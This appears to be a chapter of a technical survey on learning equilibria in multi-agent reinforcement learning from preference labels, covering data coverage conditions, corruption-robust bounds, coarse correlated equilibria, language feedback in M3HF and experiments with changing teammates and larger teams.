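Members of a team share one goal, so a single number can describe how well they are doing. A single number can't do this for the two robots at the gap, because each gets more reward if it goes first. A reasonable aim for them is a Nash equilibrium, where neither robot gains by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can find one from a fixed dataset of trajectory pairs, each with a separate label for every agent. Because the learning is offline, the answer depends on what the dataset contains.

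### Three levels of coverage

A pessimistic single agent needs data that cover only one good policy. To find out what several agents need, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- *Single-policy coverage*: the data represent an equilibrium $\pi^*$ well.
- *Unilateral coverage*: the data also represent every joint policy in which one agent departs from $\pi^*$ while the others keep to it.
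- *Uniform coverage*: the data represent every joint policy.

For the equilibrium "A goes, B waits", single-policy coverage requires only recordings of that outcome. Unilateral coverage also requires recordings of both robots waiting (A's departure) and both going (B's departure). Uniform coverage adds the remaining outcome, "A waits, B goes". The differences between these requirements grow quickly with the number of agents. In a one-step game with five agents and ten actions each, there are 45 ways for one agent to depart from an equilibrium without randomisation, nine for each agent. Unilateral coverage therefore requires recordings of 46 joint actions, including the equilibrium itself, while uniform coverage requires all 100,000.

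To measure coverage, Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in known features $\psi$ of the state and the joint action. The uncertainty about a joint policy is

$$U(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_h\lVert\psi_h\rVert_{\Sigma_r^{-1}}+\sum_h\lVert\psi_h\rVert_{\Sigma_{P,h}^{-1}}\Big],\qquad \lVert x\rVert_M=\sqrt{x^\top Mx}.$$

The first sum corresponds to the single-agent measure, and $\Sigma_r$ is again built from the differences in features between compared trajectories. The second sum measures uncertainty about the environment. Its matrix $\Sigma_{P,h}$ is built from the recorded steps, so the sum is large where there is little data on what happens next. Single-policy coverage means that $U(\pi^*)$ is small. Unilateral coverage means that $U$ is small for every policy in which one agent departs from $\pi^*$, and uniform coverage means that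 $U$ is small for all policies.

### Two games with the same data

In the two games below, whatever the row player wins, the column player loses. The dataset contains only the first and last outcomes.

| Row's action, column's action | Row's reward in game 1 | Row's reward in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 2 | 1 | −1 | No |
| 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

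In game 1, action 1 earns each player 1 point more than action 2, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1). In game 2, action 2 earns each player 1 point more than action 1, again whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is (2, 2).

The dataset fully covers the equilibrium of each game. But both recorded outcomes have reward 0 in both games, so a Bradley-Terry teacher picks each with equal probability, and the labels have the same distribution whichever game produced them. Exact rewards for the recorded outcomes would not distinguish the games either.

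Now suppose that the row player chooses action 1 with probability $p$ and the column player does so with probability $q$. In game 1 the row player expects $p-q$ and could gain $1-p$ by always choosing action 1. The column player could gain $1-q$ in the same way, so the Nash gap is $2-p-q$. In game 2 the gap is $p+q$. The two gaps add up to 2, which means that any policy has a gap of at least 1 in one of the games. The best an algorithm can do is to randomise equally and accept a gap of 1 in both. (Zhang and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, which halves these numbers.)

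Pessimism helped the delivery van because the value of the route it took did not depend on the route it avoided. In a game, whether (1, 1) is an equilibrium depends on the values of the untried alternatives, so the learner cannot ignore them.

### Choosing the smallest pessimistic gap

Unilateral coverage supplies the missing information, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it is sufficient. Their algorithm has three steps:

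1. Fit each agent's reward to its own labels, and keep the set of all rewards that fit reasonably well.
2. For every joint policy $\pi$, calculate a low estimate $\underline V_i^{\pi}$ of what agent $i$ earns and a high estimate $\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ of what it could earn with a best response.
3. Output the joint policy with the smallest value of $\sum_i\big[\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-\underline V_i^{\pi}\big]$.

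Suppose the data come from game 1 and cover (1, 1) and both departures from it. The learner knows these three rewards to within 0.1, but knows only that the reward for (2, 2) lies between −1 and 1.

| Joint policy | True Nash gap | Pessimistic estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |

The learner chooses (1, 1). Both estimates in the second step err toward making the gap look larger, so with high probability the chosen policy's true gap is no larger than its estimated gap. That estimate is no larger than the estimated gap of the equilibrium that the data cover. The equilibrium's estimated gap is small because the data also cover every departure from it. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which equilibrium this is.

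The third step is the obstacle in practice because it searches all joint policies. With ten states and two agents who have two actions each, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, ways to assign joint actions to states. Policies that randomise or change over time add infinitely many more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not computationally efficient and use a different one in their experiments.

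The theorem also has a technical weakness. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, but the measure $U$ uses the features of single steps. In a one-step game with four joint actions and a separate feature for each, the reward part of $U$ never falls below 0.5, however many comparisons the dataset contains, because adding a constant to all four rewards does not affect any comparison. As stated, the bound on the Nash gap therefore does not shrink to zero in such a game. The flaw can probably be fixed, since adding a constant does not change any agent's incentives, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already dealt with the problem for one agent by subtracting a reference vector. The example of the two games does not depend on $U$.

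### A method that runs

The practical method of Zhang and colleagues trains a reward network on all the agents' labels and then trains the agents offline on the network's predictions. It adds two things to this familiar approach.

The first is a penalty on sudden changes in the predicted reward. The Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish rewards of (1, 1, 1) from (0, 0, 3), but an agent usually learns faster from the steadier ones. The reward network therefore also minimises

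$$\frac{\alpha}{\text{Var}(\hat r)}\sum_h\lVert\hat r_h-\hat r_{h+1}\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Before division by the variance, the sum is 0 for the first set of rewards and 9 for the second.

The other addition is a form of pessimism. A second network imitates the dataset and estimates the probability $\pi_b$ of each recorded action. The agents then maximise the standardised reward plus $\beta\log\pi_b$, with this second term limited to between −10 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the term subtracts 0.7 from the reward for an action that the recorded agents take half the time, and 4.6 for one that they take 1% of the time.

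This method differs from the theory in ways that matter for conflicting interests. It adds the agents' rewards together and trains them by value decomposition, which is meant for cooperative teams. The reward network also sees only the state and the agent's own action. At the gap, going earns robot A 2 points or costs it 3, depending on what B does at the same moment, and such a network would have to give both cases the same reward. (In longer tasks, the next state may reveal the collision.)

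### Results on four tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three small simulations and on Overcooked. In Spread, the agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other one knows. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Overcooked, two cooks gather ingredients, cook them and serve the dishes for 400 steps. A script generated all the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true returns.

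The datasets were the same size but mixed four kinds of play in different proportions: experts only, experts with one less skilled partner, less skilled agents only, and random actions. The table gives average returns for three of the tasks. The last column comes from MABCQ, another offline algorithm, which avoids actions that are rare in the data.

| Dataset | Experts / one weaker / all weaker / random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked | Overcooked, MABCQ |
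|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 | 239.3 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 50 / 25 / 0 / 25% | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 | 215.0 |
| Mix-Expert | 75 / 0 / 0 / 25% | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 | 50.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0% | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Replacing some expert play with worse play helped a lot in Overcooked. In Reference, expert play alone was clearly inadequate because the reward network learned almost nothing from comparing experts with experts. Adding random play solved the problem without recordings of a single weaker agent. A single agent has the same difficulty when all its clips look alike, so this result is only weak evidence about games. In Spread, the choice of dataset made no difference, and in Tag, which demands precise movements, the quality of the play mattered more than its variety.

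The evidence for unilateral coverage is therefore the difference between 221.8 and 35.3 in Overcooked, which is large, although returns varied widely between runs, with spreads of 27 and 55. But the weaker partner also added play of intermediate quality, which may help in learning a reward regardless of which agent produces it. A dataset with the same amount of play by two weaker agents would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. A less skilled partner also represents only a few of the departures that the theorem requires.

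Smoothing the rewards helped on two of the four tasks. Removing it lowered the return from −20.8 to −22.2 in Spread and from −18.9 to −21.9 in Reference, but raised it from 28.9 to 30.8 in Tag and from 238.9 to 240 in Overcooked. The result in Tag makes sense because predators earn their reward at the moment of a catch, so the predicted reward should peak suddenly there.

The penalty for unusual actions mattered more. In Overcooked, the agents scored 0 without it, 150 with $\beta=1$ and 240 with $\beta=100$. At the highest setting, the penalty takes several points off almost any action that the recorded agents do not take nearly every time, so the agents are probably imitating the most common behaviour more than pursuing the learned reward. The method also performed badly with larger teams in Spread. With seven agents, it scored −25.5 per agent using the Mix-Unilateral data, worse than the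 −23.6 scored by agents that moved at random.

Zhang and colleagues report returns, not Nash gaps. Three of the four tasks are cooperative, and in Tag they fixed the prey's policy in advance, so the predators became a team in an unchanging environment. The experiments support using varied data for cooperative learning, but they do not test whether the method finds an equilibrium between agents with opposing interests. One could test this by retraining each agent in turn while the others keep their policies. The total improvement would be a lower bound on the Nash gap.

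### When some of the labels are false

A dataset can cover the right behaviour and still be deliberately corrupted. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker sees the whole dataset and can change up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples, both trajectories and labels. Like the theorem on unilateral coverage, their analysis assumes linear rewards and Bradley-Terry teachers.

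With uniform coverage, the algorithm first fits each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the comparisons that fit worst. It then uses a regression method that tolerates some false data to make high and low estimates of every policy's value, and outputs the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap.

Unilateral coverage makes this harder because many rewards may fit the remaining comparisons. The algorithm searches these for rewards that maximize the gap at the covered equilibrium, then chooses the policy with the smallest gap under those rewards. The equilibrium is unknown, so the algorithm cannot calculate which way to adjust the rewards. Nika and colleagues show that it can instead use an approximate direction, based on the difference in average features between the two policies that produced the recordings.

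| Aim and coverage | How the error grows with the false fraction $\epsilon$ | Effect of reducing $\epsilon$ from 4% to 1% | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, uniform | Almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ | Error falls to about a quarter | Intractable |
| Nash equilibrium, unilateral | In proportion to $\sqrt\epsilon$ | Error falls to a half | Intractable |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, unilateral | In proportion to $\sqrt\epsilon$ | Error falls to a half | Quasi-polynomial |

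The table covers only the error due to false data. There is also an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of samples. Under uniform coverage, the rate at which the error from false data grows with $\epsilon$ is the best possible up to small factors. Under unilateral coverage, the rate matches known results for a single agent, but Nika and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm exists.

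These rates do not give useful guarantees for realistic tasks. Under uniform coverage, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode and exceeds 22,000 for ten steps. Under unilateral coverage, the main term for two agents, ten steps, ten features and 1% false samples is about 360, even before dividing by the coverage coefficients, while the largest possible Nash gap in such a game is about 126. Nika and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how well the algorithms would do on typical data.

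When agents have different interests, their owners also have a reason to lie. If A's owner claims that A would rather collide than wait, the only remaining equilibrium is "A goes, B waits", which A prefers. The theorems do not protect B from this, because a sample counts as false if any label in it is false. An owner who lies about robot A in most comparisons therefore pushes the share of false samples over the limit of one half, even if all of B's labels are true.

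### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even when all the rewards are known. Nika and colleagues therefore seek a weaker solution, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents may coordinate their random choices and no agent can gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own while the others continue as before. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents randomise independently.

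At the gap, the robots could follow a traffic light that half the time lets A go first and half the time lets B go first. Each robot's expected payoff is then 1.5. If A ignored the light and always went, it would earn 2 half the time and lose 3 the other half, for an average of −0.5. If it always waited, it would average 0.5. Neither robot gains by ignoring the light, and both do much better than in the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/3.

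A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute because simple learning rules can produce it. An agent's *external regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. If all the agents keep their average regret small, the record of their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the game. At each step, the agents repeatedly play against one another with the estimated values as payoffs, giving more probability to actions that have done well.

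The main term in the running time is $(nd)^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $d$ the number of features. The running time is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$. With two agents, ten features and $\epsilon=0.01$, the term is about a million. With 1,000 features it is about $10^{15}$, so the algorithm is feasible only for small problems.

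The weaker goal also allows worse outcomes. Suppose the traffic light is faulty and sends both robots into the gap 10% of the time, but lets each go alone 45% of the time. Each robot's expected payoff is still 1.05, compared with 0.55 for always waiting and −0.75 for always going. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the robots collide in one attempt out of ten. The robots also need to see a common signal when they act, so this solution doesn't work for agents that must act entirely on their own.

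### Which equilibrium to choose

The Nash gap is zero at every equilibrium, so minimising it does not favour one over another. With unilateral coverage, the data may determine which equilibrium is chosen without anyone noticing. For example, a dataset that covers "A goes, B waits" and the departures from it might not contain "A waits, B goes". The algorithm then assigns the missing outcome a large pessimistic gap and lets A go first.

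If the data cover all the outcomes, both orders have an estimated gap near zero, so small errors determine which one is chosen. The robots must at least settle on the same order. If each plays its part of the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide. Games between two players with exactly opposed interests don't have this problem, because all their equilibria have the same value, and players who take their parts from different equilibria are still in equilibrium.

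Some equilibria are worse for every agent than others. In the tray example, the robots earn 10 if both go left and 1 if both go right, and each robot's own labels show that it prefers left. A learner can therefore reject "both right" without putting the two robots' rewards on a common scale. But the data must include both equilibria, and unilateral coverage of "both right" includes only that outcome and the two in which the robots go different ways.

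When the agents disagree, as at the gap, choosing the highest total reward requires their rewards to be on a common scale, which separate labels do not reliably provide. A traffic light that gives each robot the same chance of going first avoids comparing their rewards and treats the robots alike. But if one robot is carrying something urgent, equal turns may be a poor choice, and somebody has to judge the outcomes for both robots together.

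The choice between kinds of equilibrium also depends on how much one trusts the size of the learned rewards. Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, studies teachers who reveal only which of an agent's actions is better when the other agents' actions stay fixed. These comparisons are enough to identify pure Nash equilibria, in which no agent randomises, but generally not coarse correlated equilibria, because checking those requires averaging gains and losses over different situations. Barakat proves that the only coarse correlated equilibria that remain equilibria under every change of reward scale consistent with the same preferences are those that randomise among pure Nash equilibria.

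The two traffic lights illustrate the difference. Suppose the payoff from a collision is −100 instead of −3. Each robot's preferences stay in the same order, because waiting was already better than going when the other robot goes. The working light is still an equilibrium, but the faulty one no longer is, because each robot expects −8.65 from following it and would do better by always waiting. When the robots randomise independently, their equilibrium probability of going also falls, from 1/3 to about 1/50.

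Bradley-Terry teachers reveal the size of a difference through how often they make mistakes. The efficient algorithm of Nika and colleagues relies on this, so replacing Nash equilibrium with a weaker goal makes the computation easier but can make the result more sensitive to errors in the size of these differences. Real teachers' mistakes probably do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula closely, so an equilibrium without randomisation seems the safer target where one exists. It has less of an advantage in games that involve chance, because even an agent's best action can then depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

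### Learning while the game goes on

Collecting new comparisons during play removes the need for a dataset that already contains every departure from an equilibrium. In Barakat's algorithm, each agent has a continuous action, such as a speed, and repeats three steps:

1. It draws a random direction and considers two actions, one shifted slightly in that direction and the other by the same amount in the opposite direction.
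2. A teacher says which of the two is better for this agent, given what the others are currently doing.
3. The agent moves its action a small step towards the preferred side.

Barakat proves that, under further conditions on smoothness and step sizes, the agents' actions converge to the set of Nash equilibria in *ordinal potential games*. In these games, one common function increases whenever any agent makes a change that it prefers. The robots at the gap have such a function, which is high when exactly one of them goes. No such function exists if A wants to share a gap with B while B wants to avoid A, because their preferred changes form a cycle. The teacher can give wrong answers at a constant rate, as long as that rate is below one half. But each question is about what would happen if only one agent changed its action, and two ordinary recordings from different moments do not show this.

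Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, allow any finite game that the agents play repeatedly, but aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium. After each round, an agent sees a ranking of its possible actions, drawn from a generalised Bradley-Terry model. It estimates the value of each action from its most recent rankings and passes the estimates to a standard low-regret learning rule.

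This can fail if the values change too fast. Liu and colleagues construct reward sequences on which no algorithm can keep its regret low when the rankings are fairly consistent and reflect only the current round. Recent rankings then don't show what an action is worth now. The problem disappears if all the agents change their policies slowly, since each agent's rewards then also change slowly. Under these conditions, the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

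As in the single-agent case, a very consistent teacher reveals little about the size of a difference. A lower $\tau$ means a more consistent teacher, and the error bound includes the factor $\tau(e^{1/\tau}+1)^2$, which is about 14 for $\tau=1$ and 49 million for $\tau=0.1$. Liu and colleagues note that when the rankings contain no mistakes, the general method for estimating values no longer works, but the agents can still compute an equilibrium.

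Both of these algorithms treat games with a single step, so an action never affects which situation the agents face next. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) gives an online algorithm that finds coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games with numerical rewards, without trying every joint action. The bound on the number of episodes it needs grows with the largest number of actions available to any one agent, which is 10 for the team of five agents with 100,000 joint actions. The bound also grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64. An agent that had to learn its rewards from comparisons would need more data to estimate how much each action is worth.

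## Tests with human teachers and with agents learning at the same time

Nearly all the labels in the multi-agent experiments came from scripts or language models, so the experiments give little idea of how much data people could supply or how good it would be. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with human teachers, but it uses comments in ordinary language instead of comparisons.

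| Study | Who gave the labels | How many | When | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Script | 384,000 pairs per dataset (9,600 in Overcooked), with a label for each agent | Offline | 2 to 7 |
| O-MAPL | Script or GPT-4o | 2,000 pairs per battle, 1,000 per robot | Offline | Up to 20 |
| AMADPO | Script | 500 pairs, plus 3,000 labelled by a predictor | Offline | Varies by map |
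| Boat swarm | Script written by ChatGPT | 10,000 episodes per rule, with a mark for each boat | Before fine-tuning | 5 |
| MAGPIE | One script per agent | 300 pairs per agent in each session | Online | 2 to 6 |
| *MARS-RA* | Multimodal model | 2 answers per pair of robots in each round | Online | 2 to 4 |
| Dai and colleagues | Script | 400,000 or 2 million answers per update | Online | 4 or 20 |
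| *M3HF* | Human observers, not described | At most 5 rounds of comments | Online | 3 or 5 |

*DPM* and the method that Lin and colleagues tested on the two switches also relied on language models, as did one of the two versions of IMAP.

### What scripted labels leave out

In January 2025, Bui and colleagues wrote that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. None of the later studies in the table uses one, though one may now exist. In *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, a thesis summary published in March 2026, Mattson wrote that learning from human feedback had still not been fully extended to teams.

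Labeling time alone doesn't explain the lack of human teachers. The contractors in the 2017 study took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At that speed, one person could label the 2,000 pairs for one of O-MAPL's battles in two or three hours, or longer if the clips are hard to follow. The two-agent Reference task of Zhang and colleagues has two labels for each of its 384,000 pairs, which would take one person 640 to 1,070 hours at the same speed.

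Scripts also avoid most of the difficulty of judging a team. Zhang and colleagues' script reads each agent's return, and at its default setting it picks the better of two runs 99.3% of the time when the returns differ by one standard deviation. It can judge seven agents as easily as two. For single agents, Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5% to 10% of their contractors' labels. None of the studies in the table gives a corresponding figure for people judging teams, or checks whether two people prefer the same clip. *MARS-RA* checks for circular rankings, but its judge was a multimodal model, and the check can't detect rankings that are consistent but wrong.

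Language models also work from different information than people do. GPT-4o labelled O-MAPL's battles from exact figures for health, positions and weapon cooldowns, which a person would have to estimate from a crowded screen. Bui and colleagues could not extract similar details from the recorded states of their simulated robots, so the robot tasks have no language-model labels.

Kim and colleagues want to capture knowledge that experts cannot easily put into rules, such as an air traffic controller's split-second judgements, but the labels in their boat study came from a program that checked episode logs against three explicit rules. Anyone who can write such a program already has something close to a reward function. The study supports marking individual boats, but it does not test whether people can convey a preference they cannot write down.

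### Comments instead of comparisons

In *M3HF*, the agents begin with the task's ordinary reward, which is too sparse for them to learn from quickly. Training pauses at regular intervals so that a person can watch a video of the team and comment on what should change. Each round then has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for everyone.
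2. For each agent, GPT-4o chooses a reward template and fills in the details. The templates cover distances, actions, the state of objects, time taken and combinations of these.
3. The new reward term joins the agent's earlier ones in a weighted sum, and the earlier ones lose some of their weight.
4. The agents train on this sum. If their score on the original reward improves, the new term gains weight, and otherwise it loses weight.

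For example, if the observer wants the red chef to fetch the onion, the new term is

$$r(s,a)=-\lVert x_{\text{chef}}-x_{\text{onion}}\rVert,$$

where $x$ denotes a position. The chef therefore loses less reward the closer it is to the onion. A comparison between two clips would have conveyed one bit without mentioning the chef or the onion, whereas the comment does the credit assignment directly. The translation into a reward can still cause problems, because this term keeps drawing the chef towards the onion after somebody has chopped it.

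The original reward also loses weight as comments accumulate. With a decay factor of 0.9 and no adjustments for performance, its weight falls from 1 to 0.64 after the first comment and to 0.21 after the fourth. The check in step 4 still depends on the original reward, so the method needs a task reward that is correct, even if it is hard to learn from.

Most of the tests used a version of Overcooked in which three chefs prepare and deliver a salad. The kitchen is a 7-by-7 grid, and each chef sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. A correct salad earns 200 points. Wang and colleagues report that their method beat algorithms trained without comments in three kitchens and with two recipes, using three runs per method. They also removed parts of the method in a kitchen where a partition forces the chefs to cooperate:

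| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments only at the start of training | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without GPT-4o's parsing | 45.3 |
| Parsing, but no adjustment of the weights | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |

Independent learners with only the original reward reached 27.4 by the end of training. In another test with the same kitchen and recipe, the full method scored 164.8 after 400 of the 1,000 training iterations. The paper does not explain the difference, though the lower figure may be an average over training. With a hand-written bonus for picking up or chopping any ingredient, the score reached 94.9 after 1,000 iterations, so a simple reward could improve scores considerably without an observer, though more slowly.

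The method also did well in five-a-side football against the game's built-in team. The observer typically watched a 60-second clip and gave advice, such as telling the players to run into space. The team trained with this advice won more often than teams trained without it and did better on most other measures, including good shots.

Wang and colleagues do not say who gave the comments, how many people took part or whether they knew how the method worked. The experiments show that a few well-aimed comments can help a team, but not how often people would give such comments.

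The researchers tested poor feedback by simulating it in every round. In their example, the comment congratulates the chefs on completing two salads and says there is nothing to improve, although they were coordinating badly. The agents ended up performing only slightly worse than independent learners that received no comments. This is a mild test because empty praise does not tell the agents to do anything harmful. An instruction that sent all three chefs to the same onion would be a harder test.

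Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss that bad comments can cause, but the limit is too high to be useful. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 200, it is more than 13,000 points before any comment has helped.

They also tried replacing the observer with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal model from 2024. Its advice was vague, such as to improve coordination, and helped little. Newer models may do better.

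### When the other agents change

A comment or comparison can become outdated when the other agents learn. Suppose robot B always waits at the gap. Robot A earns 2 points by going and 0 by waiting, so a Bradley-Terry teacher judging on A's behalf prefers going in about 88 of 100 comparisons. Then B learns to go every time. A now loses 3 points by going and earns 1 by waiting, so the teacher prefers going in only about 2 of 100 comparisons.

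A reward model that takes both robots' actions as input can still use the old answers, although they describe outcomes that no longer occur. A model that takes only A's action as input, like the network of Zhang and colleagues, must be fitted to both the old answers and the new ones that contradict them. After 100 old comparisons, it needs about 80 new ones before it assigns waiting the higher reward. After 100 new comparisons, its reward for waiting is only 0.2 higher, whereas the true difference is 4.

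Deleting the old answers would speed up the correction, but A would have to learn everything again if B went back to waiting. If the teacher judges by regret, seeing both actions in the clip may not be enough either, because how good a choice was also depends on what B would do afterwards.

Relabelling updates the stored rewards, as in PEBBLE, but cannot correct an outdated comparison or an outdated next state. New questions can supply the missing judgements, and relabelling then applies what the reward model has learned to old experience.

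Mu and colleagues tested these two remedies, continuous questioning and relabelling, by removing both from MAGPIE in the landmark task, Spread. They conclude that both are essential, but removing them together cannot show how much each contributes. A single agent also needs new labels as it improves, so the result does not isolate the effect of changing teammates.

The evidence for repeated comments in *M3HF* has a similar weakness. The return was 102.7 with repeated rounds of comments and 43.1 with comments only at the start, but the repeated rounds also provided more comments. Observers at the start could comment only on an untrained team, as in the 2017 Pong experiment with early labels.

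Dai and colleagues avoid outdated labels by asking new questions before every update, which is one reason they need so many answers. Liu and colleagues prove that recent rankings are enough in repeated one-step games if all the agents change slowly. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, collect labels only from the original boats. They then fine-tune all five boats for 10 million steps without new feedback, so the reward model has to score behaviour that the boats develop together.

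Many of these tests also use opponents that don't learn. The prey in Zhang and colleagues' Tag task follows a fixed policy, the boats' attackers head straight for the island, and a built-in program controls the football opponents. Teammates still change during training, but their opponents don't learn to exploit their new behaviour.

A more direct test would train an agent twice with the same number of labels, once with a partner that keeps learning and once with a frozen partner. Researchers could then check how accurately each reward model predicts new comparisons. Repeating both runs with and without relabelling would separate the effects of the remedies that MAGPIE's ablation combines.

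### Larger teams

Zhang and colleagues tested their offline method on Spread with four to seven agents. The table gives the average return per agent over five runs, with the random policy as a baseline.

| Agents | Data with some weaker partners | Expert data only | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −31.1 | −31.7 | −50.8 |
| 5 | −28.3 | −28.8 | −36.9 |
| 6 | −26.9 | −27.2 | −28.6 |
| 7 | −25.5 | −26.3 | −23.6 |

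The learned policies' returns improve as the team grows, but the random policy's returns improve much faster. With the more varied data, the method's advantage over the random policy shrinks from 19.7 points with four agents to 1.6 with six, and disappears with seven.

Zhang and colleagues write that their approach handles larger teams without introducing new problems, and attribute the difficulties to multi-agent learning in general. The test cannot confirm this because it has no control in which the same offline algorithm is trained on the true reward, so it is unclear whether the reward model or the policy learning failed. They also kept the penalty for unusual actions at its default strength, although a stronger penalty had improved results in the ordinary Spread task.

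Mu and colleagues did include such a control, and MAGPIE performed about as well as the control in teams of up to six agents. However, MAGPIE's scripts did much of the credit assignment, and the number of new labels per session grew from 900 for three agents to 1,800 for six.

O-MAPL used 2,000 pairs per battle regardless of team size. With rule-based labels, its win rate for Terran fell from 39.5% in five-against-five battles to 23.0% in twenty-against-twenty battles, but its win rate for Protoss rose from 54.3% to 59.8%. These battles differ in difficulty as well as size, so the results do not show how many more labels a larger team needs. They also do not show whether a person could follow twenty units well enough to provide the labels.
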